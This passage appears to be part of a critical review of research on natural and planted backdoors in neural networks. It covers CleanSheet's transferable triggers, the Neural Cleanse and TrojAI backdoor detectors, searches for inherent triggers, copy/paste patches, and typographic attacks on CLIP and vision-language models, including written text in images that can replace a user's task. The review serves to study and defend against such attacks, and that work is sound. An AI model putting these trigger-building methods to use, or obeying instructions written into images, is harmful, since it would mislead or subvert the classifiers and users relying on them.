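Ge and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge by dividing each CIFAR training set into ten parts, then training the surrogates on some parts and the target, a RepVGG-A1 network, on others. When the surrogates and the target were trained on separate halves, the attack succeeded on 93.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 75.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures. The paper's text reports "around 90%" for separate data, which is true only for CIFAR-10, and wrongly claims that success on CIFAR-100 is always high.

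The attack had its lowest success rate, 39.1%, on CIFAR-100 when the attacker had the last six parts of the data and the victim had the first six, so that they shared two. This is about half the rate with no shared data, so overlap alone can't explain it.

The target's training data seem to matter a great deal. When the CIFAR-100 target was trained on half the data, it was 69% accurate, and the attack succeeded 78% of the time on average across the five surrogate sets. When it was trained on nine tenths, it was 75% accurate, and the average success rate was 97%. This contradicts Ge and colleagues' remark that less accurate models are more vulnerable. But the overlap between the target's data and the surrogate sets also grew. Some of these differences may also be luck, since they report no repeated runs.

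They also tried splitting CIFAR-10 so that the two sides had different proportions of each class, for example with most of the cats on one side and most of the trucks on the other. Average success over 18 networks was still 95.4%, though it fell to 77.2% on VGG-11-BN. This is a mild test of unfamiliar data, since both sides still had tiny pictures from the same collection and the same ten classes.

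### Speech commands

CleanSheet also works on speech. Ge and colleagues tested it on four networks that recognise spoken commands, trained on 105,000 one-second recordings in 35 classes. Success rates ranged from 70.6% to 74.8%, averaging about 73%, compared with about 3% by chance.

They think the rate is lower than for pictures because speech systems convert the raw sound into frequencies, which makes the important features harder to extract. They don't say how long or loud the audio triggers were. A trigger that drowned out the spoken word would be much less impressive than a faint one, so the 73% rate is hard to interpret.

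### Printed pictures

For a physical test, Ge and colleagues printed 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that already carried the trigger, each as a 4-centimetre square. They photographed the prints with an iPhone 12, cropped the photographs and shrank them back to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger succeeded 68.2% of the time on average across ten networks. In the full version of the paper, the results for all 18 networks average 63.5%, and the lowest is 21%, for VGG-11-BN.

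The paper suggests that an attacker could stick a printed trigger on a traffic sign, but the experiment didn't test that. The trigger was printed as part of the picture, so it was always in the right place, and nobody had to attach it to a real object. The test shows that many triggers still work after being printed and photographed, but it provides little evidence about the effects of viewing angle, distance or weather.

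### What the volunteers saw

Twenty volunteers looked at 50 altered pictures, with triggers at between 60% and 100% of full strength. They named the object and judged whether the picture looked normal, looked abnormal or had no visible trigger. Ge and colleagues reported these results:

| Trigger strength | No visible trigger | Visible but normal | Abnormal | Named the object correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
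| 60% | 24.2% | 64.7% | 11.1% | 97.2% |
| 80% | 13.5% | 58.6% | 27.9% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 5.1% | 55.3% | 39.6% | 95.8% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 54.6% | 43.0% | 94.2% |

The triggers clearly meet the condition that a person should still recognise the object, but they are not hidden. At 80% strength, the case the text highlights, about 86% of volunteers noticed the trigger. At 90%, the strength that matches the headline CIFAR-10 figures, about 95% did.

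Many of those who noticed the trigger attributed it to a watermark, a reflection or poor image quality. That may be enough for an attacker when people only glance at pictures and don't suspect tampering. A fainter trigger is harder to notice but less reliable. At 60% strength, average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to 74.8%.

### An uneven comparison

Ge and colleagues compared CleanSheet with two ways of making universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, they report success rates of 98.3% for CleanSheet, 30.1% for a version of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method, and 38.0% for Hirano and Takemoto's. They present the gap as evidence that CleanSheet is better, but the three attacks weren't compared on equal terms.

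The most obvious difference between CleanSheet and the two rival methods is the size of the changes they make to a picture. Both rivals cap their perturbations to keep them nearly invisible, while CleanSheet has no such cap, and most volunteers could see its triggers. Hirano and Takemoto's perturbations were almost imperceptible at 5% of the average magnitude of a CIFAR-10 picture, and they succeeded more than 80% of the time on a network the attacker could inspect. Above 10%, their success rate approached 100%. Ge and colleagues don't give the cap they used for the two rival methods.

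Each universal perturbation also came from a single surrogate, while CleanSheet used four. The choice of surrogate made a large difference. Perturbations built on VGG16 succeeded on other networks about 51% of the time with either method, while those built on ResNet-34 succeeded only 17% or 22% of the time, depending on the method.

CleanSheet's ablation suggests that most of its advantage over Hirano and Takemoto's method comes from its two remedies for poor transfer. Without them, CleanSheet's visible trigger averaged 42% on four CIFAR-10 networks, only slightly better than the 37% that Hirano and Takemoto's bounded perturbation averaged on the same four. A fairer test would apply the remedies to bounded perturbations too, or put the same bound on CleanSheet's trigger.

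Ge and colleagues argue instead that the cap forces universal perturbations to use non-robust features specific to one model, while CleanSheet can find robust ones. Their comparison can't show this, because the attacks differ in both perturbation size and number of surrogate models. They also point out that CleanSheet's triggers contain visible traces of the target class. But Hirano and Takemoto's nearly invisible perturbations also seemed to show the shapes of target objects when the contrast was increased.

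### A second team's results

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared CleanSheet with their own attack, UnivIntruder, which doesn't need the target model's training data. With "hen" as the target class, CleanSheet's average success rate on ImageNet was 52.9% when "hen" had to rank first and 71.0% when it only had to be in the top five. This broadly supports the original ImageNet results.

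CleanSheet succeeded between 52% and 70% of the time on five families of convolutional network, but only 24.7% of the time on vision transformers and 27.6% on Swin, a related design. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to CleanSheet's surrogates, which were all small convolutional networks. An attacker could add a transformer to the surrogates, but this would take more computing.

They also tried CleanSheet on seven commercial services, including Google's image search and GPT-4, with changes of at most 16 levels per pixel value. It succeeded on 4% to 11% of 100 pictures, averaging 8%. The limit on pixel changes makes this a harder test than the ones Ge and colleagues ran, and the services had also trained on data the attacker didn't know. It isn't clear how much each contributed to the low success rate.

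## How common are such triggers in ordinary models?

Any classifier has a trigger for "elephant" if the trigger can be as large as the picture, because an attacker can replace a picture of a bus with one of an elephant. The question is therefore how small a trigger can be and still work. The first measurements came from people looking for deliberately planted backdoors.

### A scanner that finds a trigger for every label

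*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a scanner that finds, for each label, the smallest trigger that sends other pictures to that label. Like CleanSheet, it builds each trigger from a mask and a pattern, and it measures the trigger's size by adding up the mask values. During the search, it adjusts the weight given to size so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to the chosen label.

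The scanner therefore produces a working trigger for every label, whether or not anyone has tampered with the network. To detect a planted backdoor, it checks whether one label's trigger is much smaller than the others. Suppose the triggers for ten labels have sizes 15, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median size is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The scanner multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 14.8. The smallest trigger is 85 below the median, so its score is 85/14.8, or 5.7. The scanner treats any small trigger with a score above 2 as a sign of tampering.

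Wang and colleagues tested six networks with planted backdoors and clean versions of the same networks. All six tampered networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The false alarms came from labels without a backdoor in the tampered networks, 23 of them in a network that recognises 1,283 faces and one in a network that recognises 2,622. Wang and colleagues described these labels as more vulnerable than the rest, and considered the alarms a useful warning rather than a problem.

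Passing this scanner's test is only weak evidence that a network has no natural backdoors, though, because the scores depend on the relative sizes of the triggers. If every trigger in the example were ten times smaller, every score would stay the same. A network whose labels are all equally easy to attack therefore passes, even if they are all very easy to attack.

Later scanners flagged some clean networks as backdoored. According to Tao and colleagues, the paper on one such scanner, Ex-ray, found that natural backdoors led to many false positives.

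### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI, the US research programme on planted backdoors, encountered the problem on a larger scale. Several teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them in rounds on clean and poisoned networks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) counted the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified as poisoned. There were 126 among the 1,730 clean networks in the first twelve rounds, or 7%. The rate in individual rounds ranged from 1% to 14%.

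Reese and colleagues call these networks candidates for "natural vulnerabilities". They avoid "natural trojans" in this analysis because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model, which a brittle or spurious feature does not. However, the document's opening summary uses "Natural Trojans".

To find out what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared them with thousands of random groups of equally many clean networks. The candidates tended to have had stronger adversarial training. In some rounds they also came disproportionately from one or two training sets. In the fifth round, for instance, half of them had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of eleven collections used.

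This doesn't prove that the candidates had usable triggers, because the detectors may just have worked poorly on grocery reviews. Reese and colleagues accept that they would need further work to tell these explanations apart.

### Stickers on traffic signs

In a second TrojAI experiment, the researchers searched directly for triggers in networks from the eleventh round, which classified traffic signs in pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. They optimised patches to make the networks classify one randomly chosen type of sign as another, and placed the patches either in the top right corner of the picture or on the sign. They repeated each attack five times from different random starting points.

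Corner patches 48 pixels wide worked consistently well, and 32-pixel patches did slightly worse. At 16 pixels, the typical attack succeeded less than 20% of the time, although some networks were still highly vulnerable. If the patches were square, they covered 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.4% of the picture, respectively. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the corner.

Control patches had less effect than optimised ones in both positions. In the corner, a black patch and a patch of random noise had no effect at any size, and a picture of an unfamiliar traffic sign had some effect, but far less than the optimised patch. On the sign itself, even a plain black patch sometimes changed the model's answer, presumably because it covered part of the sign.

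The clean and poisoned networks were about equally easy to attack, except that some small patches had unusually high success rates on poisoned networks. Reese and colleagues examined the patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time and started from a type of sign with a planted trigger. Of these, 73% produced the same wrong answer as the planted trigger, so the search had rediscovered the backdoor. Once they removed patches that overlapped with planted triggers, the difference between clean and poisoned networks disappeared.

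They conclude that natural vulnerabilities are real but weaker than planted ones, and that they did not distort the programme's measurements. The planted triggers almost always worked. The sentence comparing them with natural ones is garbled, but it appears to mean that no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time unless it was a recovered planted trigger. Their conclusion seems fair for small stickers on these signs, but the larger patches in the same experiment worked well enough to be a concern.

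### The football pitch on the army base

Reese and colleagues also consider a vulnerability that can be exploited without a sticker. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so a network that labels satellite pictures may learn to treat a pitch as evidence for "school". An army could then hide a base from the network by building a pitch on it. A human analyst who looked carefully would still recognise the base.

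The football pitch is hypothetical, but the researchers did test a network for other properties of satellite pictures. They adapted a vision transformer to more than a million pictures in about 60 classes, on which it was 67% accurate. Then they split the pictures of each class by time of day, month, cloud cover or geographical zone, and compared the error rates of the resulting groups. For military facilities, pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock had a very different error rate from the rest, with a z-score of −14.3.

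A z-score shows how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance, and it grows with the number of pictures, so a modest difference in error rates can produce a large score. The researchers also tried many ways of splitting each property and kept the most extreme result, which inflates the scores. An attacker also can't easily move a base to another geographical zone. The method could help find features worth manipulating, but the results don't yet show that anyone could use one to force a particular answer.

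TrojAI provides even less information about such triggers in language models. A chapter on "natural trojans" in large language models compares how clean and poisoned models distribute their attention, but it covers only planted triggers.

### Turning the definition into a search

The broadest survey of natural backdoors is the one that produced the 22-pixel patch. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, published it in 2024, two years after the first version. They now call the backdoors "inherent" instead of "natural". Their definition still has the four parts described earlier, which become three conditions in mathematical form:

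E[ L( f(x), y ) ] ≤ η

E[ L( f(g(x)), yₜ ) ] ≤ τ

E[ L( fₕ(g(x)), fₕ(x) ) ] ≤ γ

Here f is the network, fₕ is a person, g is the alteration, yₜ is the target class and L is a loss that is small when two answers agree. The limits η, τ and γ are all small. The first condition requires the network to be accurate. The second requires a single alteration to produce the chosen wrong answer on many inputs, because it averages over all the inputs the attacker wants to change. The third requires the person's answer to stay the same.

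For the search itself, Tao and colleagues write the measured limit that stands in for the human judge as a distance:

φ( h(g(x)), h(x) ) ≤ β

The function h describes the picture, φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β is the largest distance allowed. If h returns the pixels themselves and φ counts how many have changed, β is the familiar limit on the size of a patch. If h computes features such as colour and texture, the attacker may change every pixel as long as those features stay similar.

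The definition is loose because it treats the trigger as a function, which can produce a different pattern for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' method for making adversarial examples is also a function, since it takes a picture and returns an altered one. If its changes were too small to notice and reliably made the network assign pictures to the target class, it would meet all the conditions, and nearly every ordinary network would have a backdoor by definition. Tao and colleagues mean to exclude attacks computed separately for each input, but two of their eleven types of image trigger, which they call dynamic and input-aware, vary from picture to picture.

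In practice, the search allows only certain kinds of function. One kind uses a mask and a pattern. The other converts the picture into internal features with an existing encoder, changes those features with a single adjustable layer, and converts the result back into a picture. The search then adjusts the function's parameters θ to minimise

average of L( f(g(x)), yₜ ) + λ · k · [ φ( h(g(x)), h(x) ) / β ]ᵇ

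where λ and k are constants and b is greater than 1. The second term works as a soft wall around the permitted size. With b = 10, a trigger at half the limit would incur about a thousandth of the penalty for one at the limit, while a trigger 20% over it would incur six times as much. The search can use the permitted space almost freely but pays heavily for going beyond it.

### Eleven kinds of trigger

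Tao and colleagues reviewed 20 published backdoor attacks, 11 of them on images, to decide what to look for. For each, they asked whether a clean network would respond to a trigger of the same form. They sorted the image attacks into four classes by what the attacker has to keep small: the number of changed pixels, the overall change in pixel values (ℓ2), the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), or the change in features.

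The study randomly selected 20 ImageNet networks from PyTorch's official website and 20 CIFAR-10 networks from two popular public repositories, covering 34 designs in total. For most types of trigger, the search needed only 300 images for an ImageNet network and 100 for a CIFAR-10 network, but dynamic and input-aware triggers needed thousands.

These are the average success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The last column, from the 2022 version, covers triggers that only have to turn one particular class into another.

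| Trigger | What the attacker keeps small | Works on any class | Works on one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | number of changed pixels | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Dynamic: patch whose pattern and place vary | number of changed pixels | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Input-aware: pattern and shape vary | number of changed pixels | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| Composite: half the picture replaced | number of changed pixels | 99.95% | 99.96% |
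| Slight warping | overall pixel change | 31.5% | 44.5% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | overall pixel change | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Translucent overlay | largest pixel change | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Imitation of a reflection in glass | largest pixel change | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Faint stripes | largest pixel change | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Photo filter | feature change | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | feature change | 89.8% | 96.6% |

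Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors don't exist. They suggest this is because the planted version twists lines in a very specific way that doesn't occur in real photographs. A network would therefore have had no reason to learn anything from such twists.

The success rates are the highest that Tao and colleagues found among several randomly chosen targets. For the triggers that work on any class, they tried five or six targets. As with CleanSheet, an attacker who can't choose an easy target should expect lower rates.

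Triggers were also common on ImageNet, where nearly all the patches meant to work on any class succeeded more than 80% of the time. However, some feature-based searches produced no usable trigger for certain networks.

Clean networks also respond to triggers that don't copy any of the planted attacks in the survey. Tao and colleagues changed a picture's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across it. This adds a pattern that looks like raindrops or ripples on water and mostly affects fine detail. With this change, the 20 CIFAR-10 networks classified an average of 89.4% of pictures as the target class. A list based on past attacks will therefore miss some natural backdoors.

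### One word in a film review

The survey also includes 14 language models. Ten classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the other four sort news articles into four topics.

Searching for a trigger word is harder than searching for a patch, because an optimiser can't change a word in small steps as it can a pixel's brightness. The two methods that Tao and colleagues used therefore start with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. They adjust the weights gradually, then push the mixture towards a single word. Doing this for several positions produces a short string of words.

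All 14 models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. One word was enough to mislead a model called ALBERT on 84.8% of reviews from the film site IMDB. Four words misled three other models on more than 94% of reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Misleading the news classifiers more than 90% of the time took two to six words. That result is more impressive because guessing among four topics would be right only 25% of the time.

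Some of these triggers make more sense than others. The string "compelling refreshing refreshing" made the model classify negative reviews as positive, and both words are ordinary praise. "Tomatoes" made it classify positive reviews as negative, though the word isn't a criticism. This is a guess, but the model may have learned this association from the phrase "rotten tomatoes".

Adding ten words also changes a short text much more than a long one. They would hardly stand out in a long IMDB review, but the Rotten Tomatoes review that Tao and colleagues print as an example is a single 29-word sentence. Ten more words would make it about a third longer, and a reader would surely notice.

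The 2022 version adds two models that analyse computer code. Five inserted instructions were enough to mislead them more than 80% of the time.

### What does the number 315 count?

Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors in 54 models, with at least one in every model. The 2022 version gives the same total for 56 models, including the two for computer code. Neither version explains why removing two models left the total unchanged, or what success rate a trigger needed to be counted. The total is best taken as a rough sign that there are many natural backdoors.

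The survey reports results for 220 combinations of a CIFAR-10 network and a type of trigger meant to work on any class. In 118 of them (54%), the best trigger succeeded at least 80% of the time.

The size limits are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A natural trigger qualifies if it is no larger than the planted trigger of the same type. This makes the comparison between natural and planted backdoors fair, but the designers of the planted attacks chose those sizes for their own purposes. Nobody checked with volunteers whether the pictures in the survey were still recognizable. If the original attackers had used patches half the size, some of the 315 would presumably not have qualified, even with the same networks.

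The composite triggers are the least convincing. In the planted version, the network wrongly answers "cat" for a picture that is half airplane and half car. In the natural version, the search can fill half the picture with whatever suits the target class, and the published example resembles part of an airplane. If the target was "airplane", that answer is reasonable for a picture that shows both an airplane and the original object. Tao and colleagues call the near-perfect success rate unsurprising. They also require that a trigger leave a person's answer unchanged, so many of these probably shouldn't count.

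The main finding doesn't depend on composite triggers. Excluding them, each of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks still had at least three types of trigger that worked at least 80% of the time. Even an ordinary patch in a fixed place worked at least 75.9% of the time on every network.

Among existing scanners, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors in the downloaded models, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, all of them patches. The new method found 315, but much of the difference comes from searching for ten other kinds of trigger, so it doesn't show that the new method is five times better at finding patches.

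TrojAI's cautious conclusion and Tao and colleagues' alarming one conflict less than they seem to. In the TrojAI experiment, patches covering about 0.4% of the picture usually failed, and those covering 1.6% or more usually worked. The 22-pixel patch for VGG16 is between these sizes, at 0.9%. The TrojAI networks had also been adversarially trained to varying degrees, and the attacks on them started from a random class, whereas Tao and colleagues report the best of several targets. Both sets of results suggest that ordinary image classifiers commonly have triggers covering a few per cent of the picture, and that much smaller triggers are less reliable.

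These results apply to an attacker who can inspect the network. Anyone can inspect a model downloaded from PyTorch's website, but not one that runs on a company's servers. The survey also mostly covers convolutional networks trained on two image collections, plus some small language models, so it doesn't show how common such triggers are in the large models that most people use today.

### Is the training data to blame?

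Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset, and to a lesser extent from the network's design and the training procedure. They suspect that different networks pick up the same low-level spurious features.

Their first evidence is that the triggers transfer between networks. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks of different designs, then tried them on five others. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a feature-based trigger meant for any class, still changed the predictions for about half of the pictures on three of the networks.

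Next, they trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the data, and tested each network's triggers on the other two. Success rates ranged from 80.9% to 96.3%, and all the triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels. But any two of these random selections share about four fifths of their pictures, so the networks had seen largely the same data. Ge and colleagues ran a harder test with separate halves of CIFAR-10, and CleanSheet still succeeded 93.9% of the time.

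Neither experiment isolates the effect of the dataset. That would require training networks on a different collection of cat, dog and truck images and checking whether the triggers stopped working. If the same blue patch still worked, the explanation would have to lie in the classes themselves, or in photographs in general, rather than in a flaw in how CIFAR-10 was assembled.

How well a trigger works also depends on the design of the network it targets. Triggers built on two VGG networks worked well on other VGGs but much less well on most other designs. Triggers built on ResNets worked reasonably well on another ResNet but poorly on the two smallest VGGs. An attacker should therefore do better by using several designs as surrogates, which CleanSheet also relies on.

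One trigger, a patch that made models label class 5 images as class 3, worked on almost every model design. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that its cause lies in the dataset. A simpler possibility is that the patch works because the two classes look alike in tiny photographs. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, class 5 is "dog" and class 3 is "cat", and a patch needs to change less when the picture already resembles the target class.

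To test whether the triggers depend on the training procedure, they retrained a ResNet-18 several times, changing one setting each time, and tried the old triggers on the new networks. Smaller batches (fewer pictures per training step) lowered the success rates by about 20 percentage points. Changing the learning rate or the number of epochs made little difference. Switching to Adam noticeably affected the patch meant to work on any class, which fits the earlier finding that Adam learns a different mix of features. The triggers still generally worked about 50% of the time or more.

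This experiment measures whether old triggers survive retraining. Tao and colleagues didn't search the retrained networks for new triggers, so the results don't show whether those networks are any safer. A network that no longer responds to one blue patch may respond to a slightly different one.

Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that triggers built on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on it. But a trigger built on the transformer to make dogs look like cats to the classifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained visible features of the target class, while the ResNet's looked like random pixels. Tao and colleagues think this explains the difference, since both networks have to recognise cats but only the ResNet has learned to respond to that particular arrangement of pixels.

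For CleanSheet, whose surrogates were all convolutional, adding a transformer might therefore help more than adding another convolutional network. The evidence is thin, because the 72.4% comes from a single pair of classes, dogs and cats, which is about the easiest pair to confuse.

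## Can the exploitable features be identified in advance?

The effective patches that an optimiser finds often look like coloured noise, and nobody could have guessed them from photographs of the target class. If people could name the features a network relies on too heavily, an attacker could make a patch by cutting and pasting pictures of those features, and a developer could check for the weakness before releasing the model. Some researchers look for such features in trained networks, and others look in the training data.

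### Patches that a person can describe

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made their triggers with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. A generator starts from a list of numbers and builds up the picture in stages. Changing a pixel in the finished picture changes only a dot, but changing the numbers at an intermediate stage can alter a shape or a texture. Casper and colleagues searched for a change δ to these intermediate numbers:

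δ̂ = argmin over δ of E[ L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), yₜ ) + R( A(x, δ, t, l) ) ]

The formula adapts the one for the toaster sticker. C is the classifier under attack, and L is small when C outputs the target class yₜ. A applies a transformation t to the generator's output and places the result in picture x at location l. R penalizes fine-grained noise.

The attack has three main versions. In a patch attack, the generator draws a square that covers a sixteenth of the picture, and the attack pastes it into a real photograph. In a region attack, the generator draws the whole picture, and the search replaces one block of the generator's intermediate numbers, so the change blends into its surroundings. A generalized patch attack starts from a region attack, keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and cuts out that shape to paste into other pictures. Patch attacks generally worked best.

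A patch that looks like a fly and makes the network output "fly" reveals little. Casper and colleagues therefore added penalties that pushed the patch to look realistic and to resemble a specific class other than the target. The penalties did not fully disguise the target class. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane but has a pufferfish's patterning and colours, which may stand out more when the patch is small.

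They compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, with 250 disguised patches for each. The version that optimised pixels directly, as Brown and colleagues had done, was the least effective. As a control, they pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, and the network assigned that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

For a physical test, the researchers made 100 more patches, printed the ten best, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The network gave the target class an average probability of 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so results varied widely even among the best patches.

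### The traffic light and the bee

Patches designed to make the network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The network might have been responding to the circles or to some hidden detail. To find out, Casper and colleagues used a copy/paste attack, in which they pasted an ordinary photograph of a similar-looking object, a traffic light, into pictures of bees. In one picture, the network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels, so this supports the idea that the network links coloured circles near a bee with flies. In another case, blue objects made the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones.

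This method relies on a person to look at the patches, guess what they have in common and choose objects to test. For most of the attacks, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten objects. The published examples and averages also make the method look better than it is, because they include only the six pictures out of 50 in which the target's confidence rose most.

The traffic light also isn't a general-purpose "fly" trigger. When Casper and colleagues generated pictures to maximize the network's score for "fly", they saw little sign of traffic lights. The link appeared only when the search started from pictures of bees. Bees and flies look alike, so the gap between their logits is probably small.

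### A quarter of a million candidates

A year later, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaced the human guess with a search called SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, SNAFUE generates ten synthetic patches that turn one class into the other. It then feeds those patches and 265,457 other pictures, nearly all natural, through the network being tested and records the activity in the last layer before the logits. The 300 natural pictures whose activity is most similar to that of the synthetic patches become candidates. SNAFUE pastes each candidate into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the probability of the target class. It skips any picture for which the network already ranks the target class among its top ten answers, because the aim is to find unexpected triggers.

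SNAFUE found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew of. It also found that pictures of cats make a ResNet-18 mistake envelopes for cartons, and that pictures of young children make it mistake two-seater bicycles for tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the dataset. They think others come from how the network represents images, such as its association of red and orange cars with fiddler crabs.

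They then ran SNAFUE on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches this produced, 3,451 (6.9%) worked on at least half of the source pictures. When only the best patch for each of the 5,000 pairs of classes was counted, 963 (about 19%) did so. These patches covered 15% of the picture, far more than the 22-pixel patch that misled VGG16.

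As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them the same way. These patches did better than SNAFUE's, and 10.4% of them worked on at least half of the source pictures. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer may therefore do better with a piece of the target than with a cat or a traffic light. The shrunken target photographs in the 2021 study had almost no effect, but those patches were less than half the size, the target classes were random, and nobody had screened the photographs for the best ones.

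Natural patches rarely work unless the two classes already look alike. The researchers tried to make a network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as a street sign or a tow truck. Synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the pictures, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a 2023 follow-up, reports no earlier example of a natural object that reliably made a network mistake one class for an unrelated one.

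### A word on a sticky note

Written words are a major exception. CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions on the internet. It converts each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and its training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a piece of text for each possible class and picks the closest match.

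*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A classifier that uses this neuron as evidence for spiders can't distinguish the animal from the word by the neuron alone. The researchers therefore predicted that a false label would mislead the model, and it did. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. When the researchers wrote "pizza" across the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7% and that of "chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

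Text added to an image can mislead a model without naming the target class. OpenAI's research summary *multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

An attacker doesn't need the model's weights, a surrogate or an optimiser to carry out a typographic attack. Goh and colleagues point out that even a six-year-old could do it. However, the attack works only on models that have learned to link written words with their meanings. An ImageNet network could learn to respond to the watermarks on cartons, but little in its training would teach it that the letters p-i-z-z-a mean pizza.

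### Newer models and the same note

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested typographic attacks with 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes. Each note had a handwritten word unrelated to the object, such as "taxi" next to a clock. Nine people took the photographs with different phones, in different places and under different lighting. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour, leaving the note blank.

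The models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 models that match pictures with text, as CLIP does, the handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested models that combine a picture-reading component, called a vision encoder, with a large language model. These are some of the results:

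| Model | Accuracy with a blank note | Accuracy with a written word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row. On its own, that encoder picked the written word about two thirds of the time, but LLaVA 34B did so only 15% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, which a better language model can use. Size isn't the whole explanation, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion-parameter version, which scored 58.1%.

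Training data also affect how often the notes mislead a model. A CLIP-style model trained on a web collection called CommonPool was right 88.7% of the time despite the notes. The same design was right only 71.2% of the time when trained only on the CommonPool pictures that OpenAI's CLIP rated as best matching their captions. Westerhoff and colleagues think this filtering passed on CLIP's weakness. A likely reason is that CLIP gives high scores to pictures with their captions printed on them, so the filter keeps more of those.

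The best models in the table resist this attack well, but the attack is very simple. SceneTAP, a method from 2024, uses a language model to choose words that suit the scene and to decide where to put them. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, SceneTAP misled leading models even with physical text.

The newest model in the table dates from May 2025, so current models may do better. But the encoders still had this weakness in July 2026, when *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that irrelevant text distorted the representations of CLIP models, which it described as the basis of many modern vision-language models. The paper traced much of the effect to particular encoder components that respond disproportionately to text.

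Written words in a picture also work as triggers, and unlike an elephant's trunk, they can give the model instructions. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, notes that these instructions can replace the task the user gave the model. The model may then read the picture correctly and still do what the attacker wants.

Handwriting is robust in the physical sense, since it worked across different hands, phones and lighting. Handwriting and the watermarks on cartons are probably also robust under the pixel definition, but these experiments didn't test that.

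### Signals computed from the dataset

An attacker without a model to examine could instead look for exploitable patterns in the training images. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) tested whether a dataset's statistics are enough to build a trigger, without optimising against a target or surrogate model. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. For example, if photographs of one class tended to be slightly bluer at the top than those of other classes, a faint blue band would be a candidate signal.

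Many such links are bound to be coincidences. Suppose someone checks 1,000 patterns against each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and accepts a link if chance would produce one that strong only once in 1,000 tries. Even if none of the patterns was related to the labels, about 1,000 of the million combinations would pass. Mandal and colleagues used statistical controls to remove random correlations, then added the remaining signals to pictures to see whether models responded.

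The signals shifted predictions towards the expected classes more selectively than general damage to the picture did, and they worked on both convolutional networks and transformers. According to a summary of the paper, the target class rose into the top few answers but didn't consistently rank first. CleanSheet's triggers put the target first on 43% of ImageNet pictures, so an attacker still gains a lot from training surrogates.

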